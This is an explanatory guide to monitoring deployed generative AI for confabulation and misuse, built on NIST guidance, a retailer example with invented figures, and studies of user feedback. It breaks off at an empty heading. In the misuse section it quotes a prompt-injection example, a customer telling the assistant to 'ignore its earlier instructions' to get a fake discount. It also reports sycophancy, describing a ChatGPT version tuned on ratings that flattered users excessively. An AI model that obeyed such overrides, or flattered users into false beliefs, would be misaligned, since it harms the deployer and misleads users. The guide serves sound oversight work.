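# Monitoring generative AI after release for confabulation and misuse

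## Confabulation, misuse and the limits of testing before release

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Organisations use it to answer customers, summarise records and draft documents, often with a model that another company trained. Two risks need monitoring for as long as such a system is in use. The first is confabulation, which most people call hallucination: the system may confidently state falsehoods. The second is misuse: people may use the system to do harm or in ways its owner forbids. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system after it has begun at least partial real-world operation. For these two risks, most of the evidence comes from user feedback, a log of errors and incidents, and a dated history of changes to the system.

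The following example and all its figures are invented to make the terms easier to follow. A retailer runs a help assistant on its website that answers 1,000,000 customer questions a month. Its support staff also use the assistant to draft replies. The retailer pays for internet access to a model it did not train, writes the assistant's instructions and connects the assistant to the company's help pages.

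### Who can see and change what

The developer is the organisation that builds and trains a model. EU law speaks instead of the provider, meaning the party that places a model or system on the market. The deployer, in this case the retailer, puts the system to work for its staff or customers. Users are the people who type the questions. Each of them sees a different part of the system, and the usual division looks like this when a deployer rents a model over the internet:

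| Part of the system | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trains, updates and retires it | Chooses a version and can sometimes adapt it; cannot inspect the training data | Sees only its answers |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation) | May see it in passing traffic, if the contract allows | Writes and edits it | Normally cannot see it, though some users coax it out |
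| Retrieved documents (pages the system looks up before answering) | Sees at most the extracts that reach the model | Owns and edits them | Sometimes sees a link |
| Logs of conversations | Keeps traffic for as long as the contract allows | Can keep whole conversations and join them to customer records | Sees their own conversations |
| User accounts | Knows the deployer as its customer, seldom the person typing | Can identify, restrict or close them | Controls their own, and can open another |

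What the developer and the deployer each control and see depends on how the model is deployed. If a deployer runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers, it decides when the model changes, and the developer sees none of the traffic.

If the retailer's assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning a kettle, the error may have come from the model, an ambiguous line in the system prompt, an old help page, or a search step that fetched the page for a different product. The retailer can examine the last three, but only the developer can look into how it trained the model. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that generative systems often combine many third-party components and data sources, so it may be hard to trace a fault to any one of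 them.

Nor have the parties settled who must act when something goes wrong. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on incidents with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term in that bulletin for what NIST's earlier documents call AI.)

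### What counts as confabulation

NIST uses "confabulation" for cases in which generative systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content in response to prompts". The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the system's earlier statements in the same context. For example, a retailer's assistant confabulates if it gives customers 60 days for returns when the help page gives 30, or if it answers about the wrong order number. It also confabulates if it promises free delivery in one message and denies it two messages later, regardless of which statement is true.

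According to NIST, language models confabulate because they predict the next word, or piece of a word, from statistical patterns in their training data, and a likely continuation can be false. The risk is greater with open-ended requests for long answers and in fields that require expert or local knowledge. The output may include invented reasoning or citations, which make a wrong answer look checked. NIST prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination" partly because some commenters objected that "hallucination" treats software like a person.

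Researchers also use "confabulation" in a narrower sense. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) reserve it for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the model's sampling of words. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly, as KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly, as KRAS G12D. They distinguish confabulations from consistent errors caused by a common misconception in the training data, false statements a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They consider it unhelpful to group all these mechanisms together as "hallucination".

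They have a point, because the mechanism determines both how to fix an error and how to detect it. The semantic entropy method relies on the fact that asking the same question several times exposes arbitrary errors, but this doesn't expose consistent ones. Both kinds mislead the customer with the kettle equally, so a retailer that counted only arbitrary errors would understate how many errors its customers receive. NIST's wider sense is therefore better for counting errors, while the narrower sense is useful for diagnosing them.

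Even the wide definition needs edges, because several other failures look much the same in a complaint.

The most common source of confusion is an outdated document that the model repeats accurately. If a retailer cuts its return period from 60 days to 30 but forgets to update the help page, the assistant will tell customers they have 60 days. This answer meets the wording of NIST's definition of confabulation, because it is false content presented confidently. But it doesn't fit NIST's account of the cause, because the model reproduced its source correctly and the retailer can fix the error by editing one page. A reviewer therefore has to check both whether the retrieved document supports the answer and whether the document is still true, since checking only for support would miss outdated pages.

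A lie that the user asked for is a different case. When a customer asks for a made-up excuse for a late return, the system does as asked and the customer is not deceived. Whoever reads the excuse may be, so the case belongs under misuse, if anywhere. NIST similarly distinguishes misinformation, which confabulations can spread unintentionally, from disinformation, which someone produces to deceive. It adds that users may want invented content in images, audio and video.

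Omissions are harder to classify. The assistant may correctly explain that customers can return opened goods but leave out the fee, so the customer loses money even though every sentence is true. This falls outside the definition of confabulation unless the question was about fees, in which case the answer departs from the prompt. Such omissions deserve their own label in the retailer's records, because they can be as harmful as false statements and a reviewer looking for false sentences will not find them.

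The word "confidently" is also hard to apply in practice. An answer that gives the wrong deadline but tells the customer to confirm it with staff is false but not confident. Reviewers will disagree about such cases unless somebody writes a rule beforehand.

### What counts as misuse

NIST treats misuse as a source of several of the twelve risks in the Profile, not as a separate risk, and refers to "the abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans (adversarial or not)". In a footnote, it suggests one way to sort the twelve into three groups. Confabulation falls under technical faults, while help with weapons, cyberattacks and abusive imagery falls under misuse by humans. The third group covers harms to society at large. Data privacy appears in all three groups, and NIST acknowledges that some risks cut across them.

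A workable definition of misuse is using a system for harmful purposes or against its usage policy. The second part applies only if the deployer has written a policy. NIST asks organisations to establish acceptable use policies that address illegal uses, and to set criteria for the kinds of queries a system should refuse. Three cases show where the definition of misuse is hard to apply.

A novelist asks the retailer's assistant which household poison a detective might overlook. The purpose is harmless, but a poisoner could ask the same question, and the log contains only the text. If the policy limits the assistant to questions about orders and products, the request is still a breach, as is any request for a poem or homework help. If the retailer counts all of these as misuse, its figure will consist mostly of harmless off-topic requests. It makes sense to record harmful purpose and breach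 of policy as separate fields, and to allow "unclear" as an entry for purpose.

An employee might paste a client's address and payment history into the assistant to get a better draft reply. The purpose is good, but the act may still breach company policy and expose the client. NIST's phrase "adversarial or not" covers this case. It counts as misuse under the test of rules, but the right response is training or a filter that removes personal data, not closing the employee's account.

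A customer might type that a manager has already approved 40% off and that the assistant should ignore its earlier instructions. NIST calls this a direct prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts input so that the system behaves in ways its operators did not intend. The customer is trying to take money from the retailer, so this is misuse on either test. If the assistant then confirms the nonexistent discount, it is confidently stating something false, so the exchange is also confabulation. If a second customer innocently asks about offers and is told of the same invented discount, the exchange is confabulation but not misuse. The two replies may match word for word, so a reviewer needs the whole conversation to tell them apart.

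### Why testing before release leaves both risks open

Developers and deployers test systems before launch, and they should. The trouble is how little a good result rules out.

One reason is that the output varies. A model can answer a question correctly in the test and wrongly the next day, as the sotorasib example illustrates, and a rare failure needs a very large test to show itself. Suppose the retailer tries 1,000 questions before launch and finds no false answer. If the true rate of false answers is p, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, then, the clean result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%. Over 1,000,000 questions a month that is about 3,000 false answers. (All these figures belong to the invented example.)

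The calculation also holds only if the test questions resemble what customers ask, and often they do not. NIST warns that current testing before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or mismatched to the setting in which people will use the system. A system that does well in a professional licensing exam written for humans may not work reliably in that profession. Small changes in wording can alter an answer, and people use these systems in such varied settings that results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) may not carry over well. NIST therefore also asks organisations to evaluate systems in real-world scenarios, to find "issues that might not surface in controlled and optimized testing environments". The gap between testing and real use is wider for misuse, because testers have to anticipate what a motivated stranger will try, including attempts made after testing ends.

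*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds two largely organisational obstacles. Evaluators have limited visibility into complex systems that draw on outside data and other automated systems, and companies have an incentive to develop and release quickly. According to the paper, testing can identify certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social and technical surroundings.

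Systems also change after the test. The developer replaces the model, the retailer rewrites its system prompt before a holiday sale, someone edits a help page, and a new kind of customer arrives. After each change, the launch test no longer describes the system in use. NIST asks organisations to reassess a model's risks after they adapt it or connect it to documents, and whenever they use a third party's model in a way that the initial testing did not cover. NIST had already warned in the parent document, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), that the data behind AI systems can shift "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", and that complex settings make failures hard to detect when they occur.

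The most serious counter-argument comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Researchers take conversations from an earlier deployment, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off, have the new model write the next reply, and audit the replies. Evaluators don't have to think up every failure in advance, because real users have already supplied the situations. The method gives informative estimates, before release, of how often a new model will misbehave, and it answers much of the complaint that test questions are artificial.

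Replaying past conversations with a new model does not remove the need for monitoring, because the replay uses conversations that monitoring collects. The retailer would be wise to replay last month's conversations before accepting a new model, but it could not have done this before its first launch. The same work finds that public chat collections such as WildChat are a useful starting point for those without private logs, though they do not replace representative traffic of one's own. The replay also keeps the earlier part of each conversation fixed and has the new model write only the next reply, so it cannot show how a user would have responded. This matters for persistent misusers, who rely on responding to what the model writes. Old conversations also cannot contain the new uses that a more capable assistant will attract. The researchers recommend using these forecasts alongside traditional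 evaluations.

### Why the two risks need different monitoring

It would be convenient to watch for both risks with one instrument, such as a complaint button. The people involved make that impossible.

A customer who receives a confabulated answer often has no reason to doubt it. NIST points to the answers' confident tone and to automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated systems, which may grow as the systems become more reliable. The customer with the kettle learns of the error when the shop refuses the return, perhaps five weeks later, and may blame the shop. Many others never act on the wrong answer and never find out. A month with few complaints is therefore weak evidence that the answers were true, so somebody has to check answers that nobody has complained about.

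A person who misuses the assistant knows what happened and wanted it to happen. Someone who has talked it into a discount will not report this, and may give the answer a thumbs-up. People who misuse a system on purpose also adapt, rewording a request after a refusal or moving to another account. Any complaints about misuse tend to come from the people it harmed, who may not have an account with the retailer.

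Random sampling also works better for confabulation than for misuse. In another invented example, 2% of the assistant's answers are confabulated, and 20 accounts each make 50 abusive requests in a month, for a total of 1,000, or 0.1% of all requests. A random sample of 500 answers would contain about ten confabulations, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. It would contain half an abusive request on average, and about six times in ten it would contain none. One odd request looks like curiosity, so reviewers would need to see many from the same account to recognize a campaign. They can check for confabulation by comparing answers with sources, but to find misuse they have to follow accounts over time. That requires the retailer to keep identifiable records, which raises privacy questions that an anonymous sample of answers can largely avoid.

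Developers and deployers also see different parts of misuse. Someone who tries the same trick on thirty companies' assistants may look like a minor nuisance to each company. A developer whose model runs all thirty assistants could in principle see the pattern, but rarely knows who the users are.

### What NIST asks for after release

NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which the Profile adapts to generative AI. The Profile covers most of what happens after release under three headings near the end.

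NIST's MANAGE 4.1 calls for organisations to carry out a plan for monitoring the deployed system. The plan should include ways to capture and evaluate user input, let people appeal or override a result, respond to and recover from incidents, manage changes and retire the system. Under MANAGE 4.2, organisations should build measurable improvement activities into their updates, publish reports on performance and the feedback they received, and hold post-mortems to find the root causes of incidents. Under MANAGE 4.3, they should tell the relevant parties, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and document how they tracked and dealt with them.

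NIST tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses. Three actions under these headings carry the tag "Confabulation":

- MG-4.1-002 asks organisations to establish and maintain procedures for monitoring after release, "particularly for potential confabulation, CBRN, or cyber risks" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It also asks them to evaluate whether the procedures work. The retailer might do this by slipping known false answers into a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.
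- MG-4.1-004 recommends active learning "to identify instances where the model fails or produces unexpected outputs". In active learning, software picks out the cases that a person should label next, commonly those about which a model is least certain.
- MG-4.3-002 asks for policies to "record and track GAI system reported errors, near-misses, and negative impacts", a near miss being, roughly, an event that could have caused harm and did not.

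MG-4.3-002 covers "reported" errors, so it depends on the monitoring in MG-4.1-002. A falsehood that no customer notices will enter the log only if that monitoring detects it. Misuse has no tag of its own, so readers must look for relevant actions under tags such as "Information Security" and "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". MG-4.1-002 is tagged for both "Information Security" and confabulation, and is the closest thing under MANAGE 4 to an instruction covering both confabulation and misuse.

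None of the actions under MANAGE 4 sets an acceptable error rate, a sample size or an interval between checks. Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST asks organisations to set their own minimum thresholds before they approve a system for release. A retailer can therefore follow the text whether it reviews 500 answers a week or 50 a year.

The Profile is voluntary, so an organisation can also ignore it, and NIST notes that not every action suits every organisation. The July 2024 version still appears to be current. In mid-2026 the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* listed that release and no later edition, along with an April 2026 concept note for a separate profile on critical infrastructure. NIST is revising the parent framework, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and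 inclusion, and to climate change. The Profile's definition of confabulation does not rely on any of those terms, although its passage on how confabulations spread does use the word "misinformation". NIST also covers the monitoring of deployed systems in a separate publication, AI 800-4. In November 2026 it listed monitoring, evidence collection and an update of its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents among the subjects for its further work on incidents.

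## What user feedback shows about confabulated answers

NIST asks organisations to track the errors people report, but many errors go unreported. The customer with the kettle has to discover that the deadline was wrong, decide that it is worth telling the retailer, and find out where to do so. The retailer therefore receives a small, unrepresentative sample of the assistant's mistakes, mixed with complaints about correct answers.

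### The channels

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user deliberately submits, such as a thumbs-down or a complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the organisation reads as a judgement, such as rephrasing a question or leaving. The retailer could collect both through these channels:

| Channel | What it captures | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A quick verdict next to an answer | The reason for the verdict |
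| Preset reasons, such as "inaccurate" | A category that software can count and pass to the right team | Problems that nobody put on the list |
| Free text | The user's own account, sometimes with the right answer | Volume, because writing takes effort |
| Complaints to customer service | Errors that cost somebody money or time | The conversation itself; the customer may remember only that "the website" promised something |
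| Staff overrides | The assistant's draft and the reply an employee sent instead | The reason for the edit, which may be tone and not fact |
| App reviews | Opinions that nobody prompted, open to outsiders | The exchange, the date of the answer and the system version |
| Implicit feedback | Rephrasing, corrections, thanks, abandoned conversations | Any statement of what the user meant by it |

A report is of little use without the answer it refers to. With each report, the retailer should store the exchange, including earlier messages and any extracts from help pages. It should also record when the system gave the answer, when the user reported it, and which model, system prompt and edition of the help pages the system used. Suppose the kettle customer complains after five weeks, and in the meantime someone has corrected the help page from 60 days to 30. A reviewer who compares the old answer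 with the new page will blame the model for an error that came from the page.

When an employee overrides a draft, the retailer needs the draft, the reply that was sent, and a short reason from the employee. When a customer complains by phone, whoever takes the call can ask for an order number or a date and attach the conversation to the complaint. The retailer can seldom do this for app reviews.

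### From a false answer to a report

Four quantities determine how many true reports of confabulation arrive in a month:

reports = answers × confabulation rate × chance that the user notices × chance that a user who notices reports it

In the invented example, the assistant gives 1,000,000 answers a month. Suppose that 2% are confabulated, that customers notice a quarter of those, and that 4% of the customers who notice report the error. That makes 20,000 confabulated answers, of which customers notice 5,000 and report 200, so the retailer learns of 1% of the assistant's confabulations.

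Now suppose a new model writes more smoothly but is wrong more often. The confabulation rate rises to 3%, while the chance of noticing halves to 12.5%. Of 30,000 false answers that month, customers notice 3,750 and report 150. Reports have fallen by a quarter even though confabulation grew by half, because customers were half as likely to notice each false answer. A change in reports matches the change in confabulation only if the other three quantities stay constant or their changes happen to cancel out. The retailer's logs record the number of answers, but not what customers noticed.

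Users also report correct answers. A customer correctly told that the return period has ended may press thumbs-down out of annoyance. If users report 0.05% of correct answers this way (another invented figure), the first month's 980,000 correct answers add 490 false reports to the 200 true ones, and 29% of the 690 reports concern a real confabulation. In the second month, that share falls to 24% and the total falls to 635, so a dashboard that shows only the total would show a modest improvement.

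The filter also distorts the mix of errors. Suppose half of the 20,000 false answers in the first month concern the customer's own order and half concern return deadlines. Customers spot 45% of the mistakes about their order, since they know what they bought, but only 5% of the wrong deadlines. The overall chance of noticing is still 25%, and at 4% reporting the retailer receives 180 reports about orders and 20 about deadlines. Anyone who set priorities by counting reports would conclude that order errors were nine times as common as deadline errors, when the two were equally frequent.

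### How often people notice

To measure directly how often users notice false answers, a researcher would have to identify the false answers in ordinary use and find out which ones the users caught. Studies so far have used less direct methods.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about large language models (LLMs). Of the 187 who used them, 68% recalled encountering a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. The 68% counts only people who noticed at least one error, and the figures don't measure how many errors each person missed. One respondent said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

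More than half of the people who recalled a hallucination had recognised it by the poor quality of the content. That cue is missing when a well-written answer gives the wrong number of days. In the tests in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. We assumed this pattern in the second month of the invented example, although the tests don't establish that users would notice errors half as often. Not many users make up for the missing cue by checking answers. Ryser and colleagues cite one global survey in which 66% of employees relied on output without verifying its accuracy, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it.

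How an answer is displayed matters as well as how it is worded. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI answers about the internal affairs of fictional companies, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers had planted one or two errors in 63 of the 100 answers. Participants could open the source documents and had five minutes to answer three quiz questions about each case. They got 78% right with plain text, 84% when software highlighted doubtful sentences in one colour, and 88% when it used separate colours for contradicted and unsupported claims. Adding written explanations did not measurably improve the score further (87%), though participants tended to rank that version as the most useful.

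Unlike a customer asking about a kettle, the participants had the documents and a reason to consult them, so their quiz scores do not measure how often customers would notice errors. The comparison between screens is still informative, because the answers came from the same pool and the researchers rotated them among the participants. If the retailer added highlighting to its assistant, it should expect more reports even if the model had not become any worse. Faulty highlighting might reduce reports, since participants in a smaller exploratory test scored lower when the researchers deliberately switched the labels.

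### How many of them respond

People who notice an error can respond without reporting it. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) includes a survey of 61 people who used AI for work such as literature reviews, data analysis and diagnosis. Asked how they dealt with hallucinations, 51 said they cross-checked with other sources, 12 consulted colleagues or experts, 11 ignored the output, and 11 stopped using the tool. One told the model that it was wrong. The published responses do not include reporting the error to the tool's maker, though the survey may not have prompted people to mention it. People who stop using a tool are a particular problem for monitoring because they also stop producing feedback about it.

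The best-measured response rate comes from Google. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The sample covered 372 developers, who had about 6,300 conversations with about 36,000 turns. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, spread over about 2% of the conversations. The researchers attribute this to a lack of motivation, because rating an answer means interrupting one's work.

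Using 0.6% as the last quantity in the reporting formula would be a mistake, because it is a share of all turns and includes praise as well as criticism. The formula needs the share of people who report a false answer after noticing it. At 0.6%, the retailer would collect 6,000 ratings a month but could not tell from that total how many concerned false answers. Shoppers may also behave differently from professional programmers using a tool at work. The 4% in the example remains a guess until the retailer measures its own figure. It could do this by contacting a few hundred customers whose answers a reviewer has found to be false, correcting the error, and asking whether they had noticed it and whom they told. Some will not reply and others will misremember, but even a rough result would be better than a figure borrowed from elsewhere.

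*Feedback by Design* (2026) similarly describes existing feedback, thumbs up or down and short replies, as sparse, noisy and skewed towards simple acceptance or rejection. It also points out that most technical work treats feedback as labels without asking why users rarely give detailed comments. Users give few detailed comments partly because of the feedback forms.

### What feedback forms miss

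In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to study feedback forms. They inspected 40 products with generative features and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and legal specialists, each assessed three products against 11 usability criteria. The researchers then built a prototype form and watched 13 eBay users try to report an imagined problem, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive answer.

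Participants readily used the thumbs when the imagined answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. When they thought the problem was more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it or contact customer support. They were especially likely to do this if they saw the thumbs as only a vote. A retailer that counts only thumbs could therefore miss some of its worst cases, even when customers are willing to report them.

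The lists of preset reasons that Frik and colleagues examined always included quality problems such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content, and some products made users look for those options. A user who sees no such option may not realise that the company wants to hear about the problem. Some labels were also unclear. Participants took "unsafe" to mean mainly physical danger, and the eBay evaluators found "irrelevant" and "inaccurate" hard to tell apart, which makes clicks on "inaccurate" a less reliable count of confabulations.

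It was often unclear what users were supposed to be rating. Even when a screen showed a single generated item, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons referred to that item or to the whole feature. Their interpretations varied more when the screen showed text and recommended products together. If the retailer's assistant explains the return policy and then suggests three kettles, a thumbs-down may refer to the kettles rather than the explanation.

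The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which are familiar and easy to use, but adding a bold label that makes the scope clear. A separate "Report a problem" option should cover more serious issues. After the vote, the form should offer six to eight reasons, ending with "Other", let the user choose several, and include an optional text box. Product teams may reword or drop reasons that few people choose, but they should keep the ones about harm and bias, because even a few reports of these are an important signal.

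They also recommend telling users, near the submit button, what data the report will include and who will see it. Most products they examined did not explain this. Many participants assumed the form would send the conversation with their comments, but only two mentioned that it might include other data, such as location or purchase history. The retailer needs the conversation and the system version to investigate a report, so it has good reason to explain this plainly.

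This is good evidence about how people misread forms, but much weaker evidence about what a better form would achieve. The participants worked with imagined problems in a prototype, so the tests can't show how many more reports the design would bring in real use, or whether those reports would be more accurate. The products were all free, popular and available in English. The evaluators all worked for eBay, and the test users were all eBay customers. eBay funded the two academic authors, employs the other two, and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. The academic authors led the research and ran the user tests, partly to limit bias.

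### What app reviews can and cannot count

Anyone can collect millions of app reviews without access to a company's logs. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, gathered 3 million reviews of 90 AI-powered mobile apps, written between January 2022 and December 2024. They kept the roughly 350,000 reviews that contained words such as "chatbot" or "generated". From these they selected about 20,000 that also contained phrases suggesting a false or senseless answer, such as "made up" or "wrong info". Two researchers checked 1,000 of these and confirmed that 350 described a hallucination.

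The most common type among the 350 was factual error, at 38%, followed by nonsensical or irrelevant output at 25% and fabricated information at 15%. The remaining types included self-contradiction, endless repetition and malformed images, such as an avatar with three hands. Some of these fit NIST's definition of confabulation poorly because they don't involve confidently stating a falsehood, as when a chatbot types "hello" over and over.

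The paper's headline figure is that about 1.75% of the filtered reviews describe hallucinations. The researchers divided 350 confirmed reports by all 20,000 filtered reviews, although they had checked only 1,000 by hand. Of those 1,000, 35% described hallucinations. The paper gives two accounts of how the researchers chose the 1,000, and neither supports the 1.75% figure. One passage describes a random sample drawn in proportion from each category of app, which would make 35%, or about 7,000 reviews, the best estimate for the whole set too. According to another passage, the 1,000 were the reviews that an algorithm had ranked as most likely to contain a hallucination. In that case, 350 is a minimum and the true total is unknown. The paper also puts the algorithm's precision (the share of its selections that were correct) at 65%, which is hard to reconcile with 350 confirmed reports out of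 1,000.

Even better sampling would not turn the result into a confabulation rate, which is the number of false answers divided by the total number of answers. App reviews supply neither number. Users can only complain about errors they notice, and someone may use an app a thousand times and write one review or none. The apps could be wrong in one answer out of five or one out of five thousand and receive the same reviews. Massenon and colleagues warn against reading the figure as the prevalence across all app reviews, yet they also describe hallucination as a "low-frequency type of error", which their data can't show. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) repeats the figure as the share of "AI error reports" that concern hallucinations, without mentioning that most of those reviews went unread.

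Reviews with confirmed hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, while reviews that mentioned AI features without reporting any hallucinations averaged 3.5. But the ranking algorithm gave extra weight to low ratings and angry language, so if the researchers annotated the top-ranked reviews, part of that gap comes from how they chose the reviews.

A second study of reviews, which did not search for complaints, leaves a very different impression. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026) used a language model to remove uninformative reviews and assign a topic to each of the remaining 1,035,342, which covered 171 generative AI apps. In a manual check of their final method, 91% of topic assignments were correct. Reviews about AI features averaged 4.2 stars, while reviews about other matters, such as price and technical faults, averaged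 2.8. Of the reviews about the AI's performance, 80% were positive and about 18% reported limitations.

Those limitations included inaccurate answers, poor memory, inconsistent conversation and slow responses. AlMulla and colleagues have no separate category for hallucination, so their 18% is not a corrected version of the 1.75%. The two studies are compatible because one selected reviews for the language of error, while the other also included satisfied users. The second study gives a retailer with its own app reason not to rely on the average star rating, which can fall because of a new subscription fee even when the answers are as accurate as before.

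### Reading feedback from behaviour

Few users click thumbs up or thumbs down, so researchers have looked for judgements in what users type next. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the mood of each message that followed an answer from Google's coding assistant. This gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many turns as the thumbs ratings covered. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases. Agreement was highest for negative messages, at 85%.

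The method measures users' mood fairly well, but mood doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer is correct. The researchers note that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. Their first version also misclassified pasted error messages as anger because such messages are full of negative words, so they added a step to separate the developer's own writing from the pasted text.

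Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for more specific signals in two public collections of conversations. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for clarification. After labelling 109 conversations by hand, they found that such feedback made up more than half of users' messages late in longer conversations. Implicit feedback is therefore scarcer for a help assistant whose customers ask one question and leave.

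User feedback proved difficult to detect automatically. A language model given the full conversations detected only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged actually contained it. If the retailer's logs contained 10,000 feedback messages and the detector were equally accurate on them, it would find about 3,600, miss about 6,400 and wrongly flag about 2,300 others. It would probably do worse, because feedback was unusually common in the test conversations, and a detector raises more false alarms where real cases are rarer.

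The meaning of a correctly detected message is also uncertain. A customer may rephrase a question because the answer was false or because the question was vague. Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these prompts, they saw that users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests.

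### Whether a thumbs-down indicates a falsehood

In the invented figures for the retailer's first month, a thumbs-down is good evidence that an answer is false, even though most thumbs-downs are on correct answers. A false answer has a 1% chance of getting a thumbs-down and a correct answer a 0.05% chance, so a thumbs-down multiplies the odds that the answer is false by 20. But correct answers outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so the odds rise only from 1:49 to 20:49, a probability of 29%. The retailer should therefore have someone check the answer before counting a thumbs-down as a confabulation.

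Users may give a thumbs-up to conversations that misled them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automatic classifiers to examine more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A small number showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief because of the assistant, in some cases an elaborate conspiracy theory. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. By contrast, ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's suggestions in ways that conflicted with their values, and these users often expressed regret in the conversation.

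The most likely explanation is that people rate what they are aware of. Users who regretted sending a message knew that something had gone wrong, while those who had accepted a false belief did not. The study is limited because the users who give ratings are self-selected, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and the classifiers sometimes made mistakes. Conspiracy theories are also very different from return deadlines, but the same logic holds for a customer who is wrongly told that they have 60 days to return a kettle. The answer is welcome and looks helpful, so the customer may well give it a thumbs-up at the time. A company that trains or tunes its system on such ratings can make the problem worse. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively.

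### Failures that nobody thought to test for

Feedback is an efficient way to find confabulations, although it can't measure how often the assistant confabulates. In the invented first month, a reviewer who checked all 690 reports would find 200 false answers, compared with about 14 in a random sample of 690 answers. Customers also know things that the retailer's testers don't. If the assistant starts giving out a private household's telephone number, whoever dials it finds out at once, and one report is enough to reveal the problem.

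*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations. For each case, two models each revised the original answer twice, once with the user's comment and once without it. A model acting as judge then decided whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. With the comment, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

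They then took the cases in which only the revision made with the comment had succeeded, and asked the judge which of the two revisions was better, this time without showing it the comment. The judge chose the successful revision in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. An organisation that relied only on such a judge could miss errors that its users had already pointed out.

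The results from real conversations are limited because a model that has read the complaint has an advantage in addressing it, and nobody established that the users were right. The judge's decisions about success also agreed only weakly with human annotators' decisions. A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers planted known errors in good answers, for example by swapping a name or deleting a crucial detail, and wrote accurate feedback about them. With that feedback, the larger model's success rate rose from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%. Accurate feedback clearly helps, but the experiment did not measure how much real feedback is accurate.

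Much real feedback doesn't concern errors. Before their main test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the comments, and it judged that only 47.9% contained a point that would apply to everyone asking the same question. The rest expressed personal preferences, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that training models on the content of users' comments improved performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automated judges miss much of the benefit of feedback. Even if they are right, the retailer still needs a person, or a check against a reliable source, to separate errors from preferences.

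Once someone has confirmed an error, the retailer can look for other customers who received it. If the assistant gave out the household's telephone number, a search of the stored answers will show exactly how often, and the retailer can contact the customers it can identify. A wrong return deadline is harder to search for because it can appear in hundreds of wordings, some in answers that nobody has questioned, and a text search will miss many of them.

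## Estimating how often a deployed system confabulates

Because user reports can't yield a confabulation rate, the retailer has to check randomly chosen answers, including those that pleased the customer. It must decide what to count, draw the sample, check each answer against a reliable source, measure how well its reviewers agree, and report the result with an interval. All figures for the retailer are again invented.

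### What to count

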